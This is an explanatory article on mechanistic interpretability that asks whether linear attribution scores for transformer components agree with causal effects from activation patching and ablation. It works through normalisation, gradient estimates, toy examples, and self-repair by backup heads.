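# Does linear attribution predict causal importance in neural networks?

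## What do attribution scores and patching measure?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. A common task is to find out which parts were responsible for one output, such as a language model's choice of the next word. Researchers can compute an attribution score for each component, meaning each part scored as a unit (an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron), by simple linear arithmetic on numbers from a run of the network. They can also intervene by changing a component's activity, rerunning everything that comes after it and measuring how far the output moves. An intervention is a causal experiment, but it tests one component at a time, while linear arithmetic gives scores for all components at once. The question is whether these scores rank the components in the same order as the interventions do.

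Researchers use these rankings to modify and explain models. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which researchers locate the components behind a behaviour, then amplify, suppress or retrain them. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) keeps the components that matter for one task and deletes the rest, which makes the model smaller and faster. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses scores as explanations, to identify which neurons support each of several tasks. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) warns that an engineer who trusts a wrong ranking may prune the components that the model needs.

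Researchers use attribution scores because they take less computation than interventions. Each intervention requires a forward pass, a complete run of the network from input to output. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations to test for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind. Testing larger components instead of single neurons is still slow. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) studied reward models, networks that score the quality of a reply and that developers use to train chatbots. On a model with 8 billion parameters, linear scores took about ten seconds per pair of replies, and interventions on 64 components took about half an hour. The two methods' rankings of the components were weakly negatively correlated.

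Researchers still disagreed about the shortcut in the second half of 2026. *Modular Cognitive Architecture* treats one gradient-based score's good benchmark results as confirmation that the score approximates interventions well, while *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) warns that such scores can be unreliable. Part of the difficulty is that "attribution" refers to several quantities.

### The residual stream and the additive identity

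Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention sublayer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. The attention sublayer has several attention heads, which move information to a token's position from other positions, usually only earlier ones. The MLP sublayer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get its neurons' activations, and multiplies those by a second matrix.

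Linear scores are possible because neither sublayer replaces its input vector. Each adds its output to it:

x → x + attention(x), then x → x + MLP(x)

The vector at any position is therefore a running sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this sum the residual stream and usually credit this view of the transformer to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). An attention sublayer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and an MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so one can divide the total by layer, head or neuron.

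After the last layer, the network normalises (rescales) the vector and takes its dot product with an output direction. In a language model, the output direction for a token is that token's row of the unembedding matrix, and the dot product is the token's logit, from which the model computes the token's probability. To study a choice between two answers, researchers subtract one answer's row from the other's. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) does this for two forms of a verb in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, so the score is the difference between the two forms' logits. In a reward model, which doesn't predict tokens, the output direction is usually a single weight vector.

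Leave normalisation aside for a moment. Write d for the output direction, e for the embedding and c₁ to cₙ for the outputs of the n components, all at the position of the final token. Then, apart from a constant bias,

score = d · (e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) = d·e + d·c₁ + d·c₂ + … + d·cₙ

The score is the sum of the terms d·cᵢ. Each term is a single number that gives the component's direct contribution, usually called direct logit attribution in language models. Nadaf's models have 32 layers with two sublayers each, which gives 64 such terms plus one for the embedding.

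Normalisation complicates matters. The simplest common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by σ, the root mean square of its coordinates, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates and adds a bias. All of these steps are linear except the division, because σ depends on the whole sum and hence on every component. To get an additive formula one has to freeze σ at the value it took in the actual run:

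score = (1/σ) d′ · (e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) + constant

The direct contribution of component i is d′·cᵢ/σ, where d′ is the output direction with the gain and any subtraction of the average folded in. This formula is exact for the run that took place, but it doesn't determine what the score would have been if a component were missing.

Ignoring normalisation is reasonable while building intuition, as course notes from the Bau Lab suggest, but freezing its scale can make measurements inaccurate. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) checked this in one model, GPT-2 Small, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. For each attention head, they subtracted its output from the final sum, normalised again, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the frozen-scale projection. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the true change. They then fine-tuned a copy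 of the model in which fixed constants replaced every σ, and the gap fell to zero.

Dividing by a frozen σ scales every contribution on a given input by the same factor, so it changes their sizes but not their order. The gain can change the order because it weights the coordinates unequally. Nadaf takes the direction straight from the reward head's weights and treats the final normalisation as absorbed only "conceptually", so those direct contributions may rank somewhat differently than they would with the gain folded in.

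### Direct, indirect and total effect

A direct contribution is a share of a score that the network produced. An effect is the difference between the score from a normal run and the score from a run in which someone has changed something. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines effects inside a transformer using causal inference notation, where do(A = a′) means forcing A to the value a′ regardless of its inputs.

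Suppose an experimenter changes component A's output from a to a′. The total effect is the change in the score when all later components recompute their outputs from the altered stream. The direct effect is the change in the score when the experimenter holds every other component at its output from the normal run, so that A's change can reach the score only by passing straight along the residual stream. The indirect effect is the change in the score when A keeps its normal output but the later components take the outputs they would have had after A's change.

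Suppose component A contributes 3 to a score of 5, a later component B contributes the other 2, and B would contribute only 1 if A's output were zero. Setting A's output to zero while holding B's contribution at 2 lowers the score to 2, so the direct effect is −3. If B is recomputed as well, the score drops to 1, so the total effect is −4. Keeping A's contribution at 3 but lowering B's to 1 gives a score of 4, so the indirect effect is −1. The direct and indirect effects always add up to the total when the score is a plain sum of contributions, but only approximately if a normalisation step is recomputed after the change.

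If σ is frozen, the direct effect of setting a component to zero is exactly minus its direct contribution, the linear score. The sign is a matter of convention, and studies often rank components by absolute size. If the replacement output comes from another prompt, the direct effect is the difference between two projections, d′·(a′ − a)/σ. McGrath and colleagues note that the extra term, d′·a′/σ, is usually negligible if the other prompts are well chosen.

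The network computes the score at the final token's position, so a component's output at an earlier position can affect the score only through later attention heads. The direct contribution of that output is zero, no matter how much the model depends on it.

*Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) uses "indirect effect" in a looser sense. It writes the logits as W(a + R(a)), where W is the unembedding matrix, a is a head's output and R(a) is everything the later layers add, and calls the second part the indirect effect. That part includes whatever the later layers would have added without the head, so isolating the head's own influence still requires comparing two runs.

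### Patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the saved one, lets the later layers recompute, and records how far the logits move from Rome towards Paris. This second run is repeated for each component. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the procedure detects components that process the landmark but not those that process English grammar, which behave similarly in both runs.

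The prompt that shows the behaviour of interest gives the clean run and the other one the contrast run, which many papers call the corrupted run. Patching can go in either direction. Noising puts a contrast activation into the clean run and tests whether the clean activation was necessary:

patching effect of A = score(clean run with A set to its contrast value) − score(clean run)

Denoising puts a clean activation into the contrast run and tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising and denoising are not symmetric, and which should be the standard is a separate question. For reward models, a better and a worse reply to the same prompt provide a natural pair of runs. Nadaf's noising experiments patch activations from the worse reply into the run on the better one.

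Ablation is the same operation with a less specific replacement. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on another input. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts because single replacements gave noisy results. Heimersheim and Nanda treat resample ablation as another name for noising, and the two differ only in how closely the second prompt matches the first.

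Replacing an output with zeros is the crudest choice, because zero has no special meaning for the downstream layers and may push them into a state they never reach in normal use. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits* reports that, as a result, the pruned model had to keep more components to perform well with zero ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing the output with whichever constant harms the model's performance least.

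All of these procedures measure total effects, because everything downstream of the change is recomputed. Path patching measures only part of the total effect by letting the altered activation reach only one chosen later component, or only the output. Path patching straight to the output measures the direct effect experimentally, so it can be used to check projections. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) ran that check on neurons in one MLP layer and found that the two methods differed mainly in magnitude. This is encouraging if only a ranking of direct effects is needed, but a few neurons in one layer of one small model are weak evidence.

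### The gradient estimate

The gradient of the score with respect to an activation is a list of rates, one per coordinate: how fast the score would rise if that coordinate rose slightly and everything downstream responded. Multiplying the rates by the change that a patch would make gives a first-order guess at the patch's effect:

gradient estimate of A = (gradient of the score at A, from the clean run) · (contrast activation − clean activation)

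Nanda proposed this in *Attribution Patching* as a fast substitute for activation patching. Nanda's version uses the denoising direction and takes the gradient from the contrast run, while Kramár and colleagues use the noising form above.

Suppose a neuron has activation 2.0 in the clean run and 0.5 in the contrast run, and the gradient is 0.4. The estimate is 0.4 × (0.5 − 2.0) = −0.6. It would be zero if the neuron had the same activation in both runs or if the score were insensitive to the neuron. Replacing the contrast activation with zero gives minus the gradient times the clean activation, which estimates the effect of zero ablation.

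Backpropagation, the algorithm that supplies gradients during training, computes the gradient at every activation in one backward pass, so attribution scores for all components take only two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda compares the two methods for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, on a 100-token prompt. Patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Estimating the effects instead takes about as much compute as four forward passes, roughly 30,000 times less.

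The gradient estimate and the direct contribution are both linear scores, but they measure different effects. The gradient estimate approximates the total effect, because backpropagation passes through all the later layers. The direct contribution leaves those layers out. The two can therefore fail for different reasons, and evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the other.

A third quantity sometimes goes by the same name. Ye's "gradient attribution" is the size of the gradient with respect to a component's weights. For component i, with Wᵢ its weight matrices and Nᵢ the number of weights in them, the score is

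Gᵢ = average over batches of ‖gradient of the loss with respect to Wᵢ‖ / √Nᵢ

where the loss is the model's prediction error and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. This formula has no contrast input and no activation in it, and the result has no sign. It measures how steeply the error would change if someone nudged the weights. Ye acknowledges the difference and defends the choice on the ground that engineers widely prune by this heuristic. That is a good reason to test it, but the results bear only loosely on attribution patching. If training has brought the loss to a minimum, the gradient over the training data is zero for every weight in the network, in vital and useless components alike.

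### Comparing two rankings

To compare a cheap score with a measured effect, Nadaf and Ye both use the Spearman correlation, which discards the sizes of the numbers and keeps their order. Rank the n components by each measure, and let dᵢ (no relation to the output direction) be the difference between component i's two ranks. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

The result ranges from −1, when the rankings are reversed, to +1, when they are identical. Values near 0 mean that neither ranking helps much to predict the other.

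Take four components whose direct contributions have sizes 5, 3, 2 and 1, while patching finds effects of size 0.5, 4, 2 and 1.

| Component | Direct contribution | Rank | Patching effect | Rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. The correlation is negative even though B, C and D come in the same order both times, because A drops from first place to last. If there were 64 components and the only change were that the first dropped to last, ρ would be about 0.91.

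The table below compares the scores. Its second row is the exact direct effect that Baroni and colleagues computed by normalising again.

| Score | What it holds fixed | What it lets change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | All component outputs and the normalisation scale | Nothing; it divides up an existing score | One forward pass for all components |
| Exact direct effect | The outputs of all other components | The component's output and the normalisation scale | One forward pass, then one repeat of the final step per component |
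| Activation patching | The input, the weights and everything upstream of the patch | The patched activation and everything downstream | One forward pass per component and prompt pair, plus a run to save activations |
| Zero, mean or resample ablation | As for patching | As for patching, with a less specific replacement | One forward pass per component and replacement, plus a run over a dataset for the means |
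| Gradient estimate | The rates of change found in the clean run | The activation, with later layers responding in a straight line | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all components |
| Size of the weight gradient | The input data | The component's weights, by a vanishingly small amount | One forward and one backward pass per batch for all components |

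## When must the two rankings agree, and when can they differ?

Under certain conditions, a linear score must equal the measured effect, so the two rankings agree. Each condition that fails produces its own kind of disagreement, so the conditions also help to diagnose a low correlation.

### When a direct contribution equals the measured effect

Suppose an experimenter replaces the output cᵢ of component i with some other vector rᵢ. All later components recompute, and the output of each later component j changes by Δⱼ. Call the resulting fall in the score the drop. If the normalisation scale stays at σ, then

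drop = (1/σ) d′ · (cᵢ − rᵢ − sum of Δⱼ over all later components j)

The term d′·cᵢ/σ is the direct contribution. The drop must equal it if the later components' responses sum to zero along the output direction, the normalisation is frozen, and the replacement writes nothing along the output direction. Otherwise, the two might still be equal if the errors happen to cancel.

Even if the values differ, the two rankings must agree when the leftover terms shift each component by less than half the smallest gap between two direct contributions. In practice that margin is very small. In one of Nadaf's examples, the third-largest contribution is 0.91 reward units, so the 61 below it lie between 0 and 0.91 in size, and neighbours in the ranking are on average at most 0.015 apart. Tiny shifts can therefore reorder most of such a list while leaving the top few in place.

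Zero ablation meets the condition on the replacement by construction, but patching usually doesn't. A component that contributes 3 on the clean prompt and 2.9 on the contrast prompt has a large direct contribution but a patching effect of only 0.1, even if nothing downstream responds. The patching effect should instead be compared with the difference between the two contributions. *FlyHack* (2026) replaced 604 connections one at a time in a visual-system model wired according to a map of real neural connections, and compared the effects with gradient-based scores. The sizes agreed more closely when the score and the intervention used the same baseline, especially for the simple first-order estimate. The most important connections ranked high whichever baseline the score used, so mismatched baselines reduced agreement on size more than agreement on the top of the ranking.

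The normalisation condition also fails in ordinary models. Baroni and colleagues found a 49% gap between projections and exact direct effects in GPT-2 Small. The gap was 58% in a control copy that they fine-tuned with its normalisation intact, so removing the normalisation, rather than fine-tuning alone, closed the gap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks attention heads by their projections but explicitly does not assume that these add up to the effect of an intervention, because the final normalisation and downstream interactions can be nonlinear.

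The condition on later components is the hardest to meet because, strictly speaking, at least one of them nearly always responds to a change. Each sublayer normalises its input before using it, so a change anywhere in the stream alters the scale of what almost every later component receives.

### When a gradient estimate is exact

The gradient estimate allows for responses downstream, so it needs a different condition. Write M(a) for the score as a function of one component's activation a, with everything after it recomputed, and δ for the change that the patch makes. Then

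measured effect = M(a + δ) − M(a) = (average gradient between a and a + δ) · δ

The gradient estimate uses the gradient at a, the start of the patch, instead of the average gradient along the patch. It is therefore exact when the slope at a equals the average slope. This is guaranteed only if the score is linear in the activation along the whole patch.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error into two parts:

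measured effect − gradient estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score, which describes how quickly the gradient changes. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L is an upper bound on how quickly H changes along the patch. If the patch doubles in length, the Hessian term becomes four times as large and the bound on the remainder becomes eight times as large, so the estimate is most reliable when the two inputs produce similar activations. The Hessian covers the whole path from the component to the score, so curvature several layers later can make the estimate bad even if the component itself is linear.

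Zhang and Wang estimated L from three points along each patch and tested the bound. It held for 82% of component-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The estimated bound can fail because three points can miss the place where H changes fastest. In GPT-2, the median estimate of L fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, as one would expect if later layers have less network downstream to make the response nonlinear. In Gemma-2-2B, the estimate did not decline steadily.

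For a linear function, the choice among common attribution methods hardly matters. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that any method meeting three standard requirements (completeness, sensitivity and linearity) gives the gradient times the input, plus a remainder bounded by the size of the Hessian. For a linear function, the Hessian is zero, so the remainder is too. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), three methods gave identical scores on a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. The paper treats this as a check that the code works, not as evidence that the methods agree in general. The methods diverge once the probe contains a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

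Baroni and colleagues found little sign that normalisation is the main source of the curvature in transformers, though it is an obvious candidate. They compared gradient estimates with activation patching on 480 prompts, patching the residual stream before each layer in a copy of GPT-2 Small without normalisation and in a fine-tuned control. The estimates were no more accurate in the copy without normalisation.

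### A check at the last layer

There is one place where theory predicts the result of a patch almost completely. In most transformers the last component to run is the last layer's MLP. After it comes only the final normalisation and the dot product with the output direction, so no later component can respond. Suppose an experimenter patches this MLP at the output position, replacing its output m with m′. The scale changes from σ to σ′, and, leaving out the constant bias,

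change in score = (1/σ′) d′ · (m′ − m) + S (σ/σ′ − 1)

where S is the score before the patch. If the scale stays the same, the second term vanishes and the change is exactly the difference between the two direct contributions. If S is 5 and the patch raises the scale by 2%, the second term is about −0.1. The measured effect should therefore come out close to the difference in projections, and a large discrepancy points to the normalisation or to an error in the set-up.

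For some neurons, the normalisation term can account for most of the effect. Baroni and colleagues studied "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 Medium's last MLP, which have large weights and push all the logits up or down together. Such a neuron contributes almost nothing to the difference between two logits, but it changes σ and so rescales every difference. Replacing the activations of three such neurons with their averages raised the model's prediction error, but the effect disappeared in the copy without normalisation. The check is therefore more reliable for a whole MLP than for its individual neurons.

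In Chinchilla 7B, McGrath and colleagues found the pattern the check predicts. Projections and ablation effects correlated poorly except in the late layers, and the very late layers had almost no indirect effect.

Nadaf's results look different. In Skywork-Reward, one of the two reward models tested, the last MLP contributed 5.60 reward units on one pair of replies, more than any other component. Nadaf reports that the late MLPs with the largest contributions had patching effects near zero, and says this is because parallel paths compensate. That explanation can't apply to the last MLP, because every other component has already produced its output by the time the last MLP runs.

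Other explanations remain. If 5.60 is the contribution for the better reply alone, the worse reply may have received nearly as much, in which case the formula predicts a small effect. If 5.60 is the difference between the replies, the cause could be how the software handles replies of unequal length. It copies activations only along what Nadaf calls the shared prefix of the two sequences. When the worse reply is shorter, that stretch ends before the better reply's last token, where the model computes the score. Patching the last MLP then has no effect, while patching an early layer can still change the score, because later attention heads carry the altered information to that token. This would lower the late components' measured effects whether or not the model contains redundancy.

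### A worked example with four components

A network small enough to solve by hand shows how the rankings come apart. It has no normalisation, and its score is the sum of what four components write:

- E has activation 1 and writes 0.5. It also drives A.
- A writes three times E's activation, which is 3.
- C writes 1.2 and has no connection to the others.
- B is a backup for A. It writes max(0, 2 − A), which is 0 as long as A is at least 2.

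The score is 0.5 + 3 + 1.2 + 0 = 4.7. Setting A to zero removes 3, but B then adds 2, so the score falls by only 1. Setting E to zero removes 0.5 and also makes A output zero, and B again adds 2, so the score falls by 1.5. Removing C lowers the score by 1.2, and removing B doesn't change it.

The gradient estimates are based on the effect of a small change. B is inactive and stays inactive if A falls slightly, so its slope is zero. Lowering E slightly lowers the score at a rate of 0.5 directly plus 3 through A, which gives an estimated drop of 3.5.

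| Component | Direct contribution (rank) | Estimated drop from the gradient (rank) | Measured drop (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 (1) | 3 (2) | 1 (3) |
| C | 1.2 (2) | 1.2 (3) | 1.2 (2) |
| E | 0.5 (3) | 3.5 (1) | 1.5 (1) |
| B | 0 (4) | 0 (4) | 0 (4) |

The Spearman correlation with the measured drops is 0.2 for the direct contributions and 0.8 for the gradient estimates. B raises both correlations because it comes last in every column. Over the other three components, the correlations are −1 and 0.5. Having many components that do nothing on a given input could raise a linear score's correlation in the same way.

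Averaging the gradient along the whole patch, the idea behind integrated gradients, corrects the estimates here. As A falls from 3 to 0, the score falls at a rate of 1 until A reaches 2, then stays constant because B fully compensates. The average rate is 1/3, so the estimate is 1/3 × 3 = 1, which matches the measured drop. For E, the rate is 3.5 over the first third of the patch and 0.5 over the rest, which averages to 1.5 and again matches the measured drop.

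### Four causes of disagreement

The simplest reason the two rankings differ is that a component can influence the output through later components, which requires no redundancy. Removing B from the example leaves a linear network with no backup. The direct contributions are still 3 for A, 1.2 for C and 0.5 for E, but the drops are now 3.5 for E, 3 for A and 1.2 for C, so the rank correlation is −0.5. The gradient estimates match these drops exactly.

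The two rankings can even be exactly reversed. Suppose components P, Q and R contribute 1, 2 and 3 directly to the output, and that P drives Q and Q drives R, with each component's activity proportional to that of the one before. Removing P then lowers the output by 6, removing Q lowers it by 5, and removing R lowers it by 3. Early components in a transformer have more components downstream, and McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects although these layers had almost no direct effect. A negative correlation between the rankings is therefore weak evidence of redundancy, though Nadaf interprets it that way.

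Later components can also cancel what earlier ones write, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. In their simplest toy model, one component writes x and a later one writes −x. The first component has a direct contribution of x, but removing it doesn't change the output, because the later component then has nothing to cancel. No backup is involved, and because the model is linear, the gradient estimate is correctly zero.

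Dormant backups are components that write little or nothing until another component fails. In the example, removing A causes a drop of 1 instead of 3 because B compensates, yet every method in the table gives B a score of zero. A fifth component, N, that always writes zero would have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as B. But once A is gone, removing B causes a further drop of 2, while removing N causes none. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that scores using only this kind of information about one component in the intact model can't always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The linear score and the ablation agree about B, but neither shows that it is a backup for A. Whether trained models contain such backups, a form of self-repair, is an empirical question.

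Curvature means that the effect of a change isn't proportional to its size, which makes gradient estimates inaccurate. An experimenter can detect it by applying only part of a patch. Lowering A by a third, from 3 to 2, reduces the score by 1, and lowering A the rest of the way to 0 reduces it no further. The Hessian at the starting point doesn't reveal this curvature, because the score is linear in A until B switches on. Zhang and Wang's error formula assumes a smooth response. The activation functions in most language models meet this assumption, but ReLU doesn't.

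A backup that switches on partway through a patch is one source of curvature, but there are others. Suppose A affected the score only through a later component that outputs A's value, capped at 1. At A = 3 the gradient is zero, but removing A lowers the score by 1. The estimate is therefore too low, whereas in the original example it was too high.

Components interact when the effect of changing one depends on the state of another. We can detect this by removing components together. Removing A and B together causes a drop of 3, although the single drops add up to 1. Gong and colleagues also found an interaction in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Removing a group of heads together with its known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour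 and colleagues (2026) prove that the effect of patching a set of components equals the sum of their single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more.

Components in a chain also interact, but in the opposite direction. Removing E and A together causes a drop of 1.5, less than the 2.5 that their separate drops add up to, because removing E already silences A. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 Small on the same task. Some heads there detect that a name occurs twice, and the S-inhibition heads depend on that information. In all 36 pairs with one head from each group, each head mattered less once the other was removed. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined ten heads on this task and separated cooperation from redundancy. Cooperation was strongest between S-inhibition heads and induction heads, one of the types that supply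 them with information, and measured redundancy between the two types was close to zero. Three heads had almost no effect when patched alone but still contributed in pairs.

Components can interact even when the gradient estimate for each one is exact. Suppose a score is the product of two activations, 2 and 3. The score is linear in each activation separately, so the gradient correctly predicts that removing either one lowers the score by 6. Removing both also lowers it by 6, so the two single drops add up to twice the score. Direct contributions add up to the score by definition, so whenever the single drops have a different total, at least one component's drop must differ from its contribution. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* reports a real case of direct effects adding up, in which patching the direct paths of ten neurons as a group gave the same result as summing their separate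 direct effects.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also give conditions under which there is no interaction between a patched component and everything that bypasses it. This interaction is zero if the network downstream is linear between the clean and patched states, or if the effects of the two changes add. Transformers compiled from short programs often meet these conditions, because each program variable has its own part of the residual stream. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was zero for every component and input pair. Researchers use these models to test attribution methods, so a method can do well on them without being tested on the interactions that occur in trained models.

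In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, interactions between heads are strong enough to reverse a whole group's effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit for the name task lowered the score by about 4.8, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The other 118 heads raised the score when the circuit was intact and lowered it when the circuit's outputs had been replaced.

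## Why can removing a component matter less than its direct contribution suggests?

In the four-component example, A contributes 3 to the score, but removing A lowers the score by only 1 because B starts contributing. Trained transformers show the same shortfall because later components change in a way that makes up for part of what the ablation removed, which researchers call self-repair. Self-repair can change the ranking of components only if the share it restores varies between them. If every drop were 30% of the direct contribution, the drops would be in the same order as the contributions.

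### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found self-repair while tracing how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects. In their test sentences, two people such as Mary and John go somewhere, John gives something to someone, and the model has to predict "Mary". They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

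Path patching directly to the output identified three heads with large positive direct effects. Wang and colleagues called them name movers because each attends to the earlier mention of the right name and copies it to the output. Two other heads, the negative name movers, push the output away from the right name. To check whether they had missed other heads that copy the name, the researchers ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

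When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, they found that other heads had taken over, and they labelled the eight with the largest direct effects "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of these heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first mention of the wrong name, and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses.

Gong and colleagues measured how the backups compensate for removing the name movers, using their own prompts, where the margin between the names started at 2.57. The removal reduced the margin by 0.28, while the eight backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups were therefore already contributing about a third of that amount in the intact model. "Backup" here means only that they contribute much more once the name movers are gone.

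Some of the recovery comes from weaker suppression, not from other heads replacing the ones removed. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studied head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7), one of the two negative name movers. When earlier components already predict a word that has appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. An ablation that preserved only this behaviour kept 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text. When the name movers are removed, there is less copying to suppress, so the negative heads lower the right name's logit less and the margin partly recovers.

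McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's direct contribution before and after the ablation to see how much of the repair this explains. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. The backup heads work differently. They attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so ablating the name movers makes the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it.

Researchers only partly know what holds the backup heads back. For most of these heads, deleting the right name's output direction from the name movers' output made little difference, so the signal must lie in some other part of that output. A direct contribution measures only the projection onto the output direction, so it can't detect such a signal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads one by one from Pythia-410M, an open language model. As more heads were removed, copy suppression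 faded almost to zero and the backup response grew. But when the experimenters left those ten heads running and deleted only their direct input to the backup heads, the backup heads barely responded. At least in that model, part of the signal seems to travel through other components.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues tested whether self-repair extends beyond one small model and one grammatical task. They gave 1,209 prompts to Chinchilla 7B, each asking for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete played. At the final token, they measured how much each attention layer and each MLP layer contributed directly to the logit of the most likely next token, and how much that logit changed when they resample-ablated the layer.

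The researchers expected ablating a layer to have a larger effect than its direct contribution suggests, because ablation removes that contribution and may also break later layers that rely on it. For most prompts and layers, the effect was smaller.

To explain this and the poor correlation outside the late layers, they ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct contributions of all the others. In their main example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Many of the late MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the most likely token, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

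In their toy model of erasure, a later component adds −x to the x that an earlier one writes, which leaves an output of 0. The counterpart for self-repair has an earlier component that normally writes the input, u, and a later one that adds

f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Setting x to zero again leaves the output unchanged, this time at u. The mismatch between the two scores therefore can't distinguish a component whose output never reached the answer from one that supplied the whole answer until something replaced it.

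McGrath and colleagues then measured the compensation across the whole dataset. For each ablation, they added up the changes in the later layers' direct contributions and compared the total with the ablated layer's direct effect. The two were barely related in early layers, as expected, since those layers have almost no direct effect. The relation was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

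The 92% figure measures how predictable the response was across prompts, not how much of the loss was repaired. The slope of the line shows how complete the response was, and it was below 1 at every layer after the 13th. In the middle layers, compensation restored roughly 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that were erasing less, so it isn't the best example of one attention layer replacing another. Attention layers contributed more to the response when the ablated layer was earlier.

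A fixed slope would mostly preserve the ranking of prompts by one layer's importance, because removing the layer would cause a larger drop on prompts where it contributes more. But the slope changed with depth. Researchers usually want to rank layers, and that ranking compares components whose removal later layers compensate for to different degrees.

It is unclear why a network would learn to compensate for damage that never happens in use. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so might encourage it to develop backups. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because Chinchilla 7B, which also self-repairs, was trained without dropout. They conjectured instead that training sometimes breaks a component by accident, which would favour networks that still work without it, but they did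 not test this. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) shows that further training can strengthen self-repair. During fine-tuning on the name task, the network's compensation for the loss of head 9.9, one of the name movers, grew steadily before shifting abruptly. The paper suggests dropout and a growing number of backup heads as causes, but does not test either.

### Single heads on ordinary text

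Ablating a whole layer is a large disturbance, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads in several model families on general text, using a million tokens for most of the models. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

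If a head contributes 0.5 and its ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They concentrated on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct contribution was largest, so that each head had a substantial effect to repair. On average, many heads in later layers showed repair, usually partial. But the amount restored varied widely, even for a single head, from nothing to more than the head had contributed, in which case ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Some heads in Pythia-410M had sizeable direct contributions but no visible relation across tokens between the contribution and the effect of ablation. Because of this variation, ranking heads by direct contribution can give a different order from ranking them by the effect of ablation.

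Part of the repair happens without any later head or MLP layer. In models whose attention and MLP sublayers run in parallel, only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head, so the formula for the last MLP also applies to that head. The repair comes mainly from the formula's second term, (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit, where σ and σ′ are the normalisation scales before and after the ablation.

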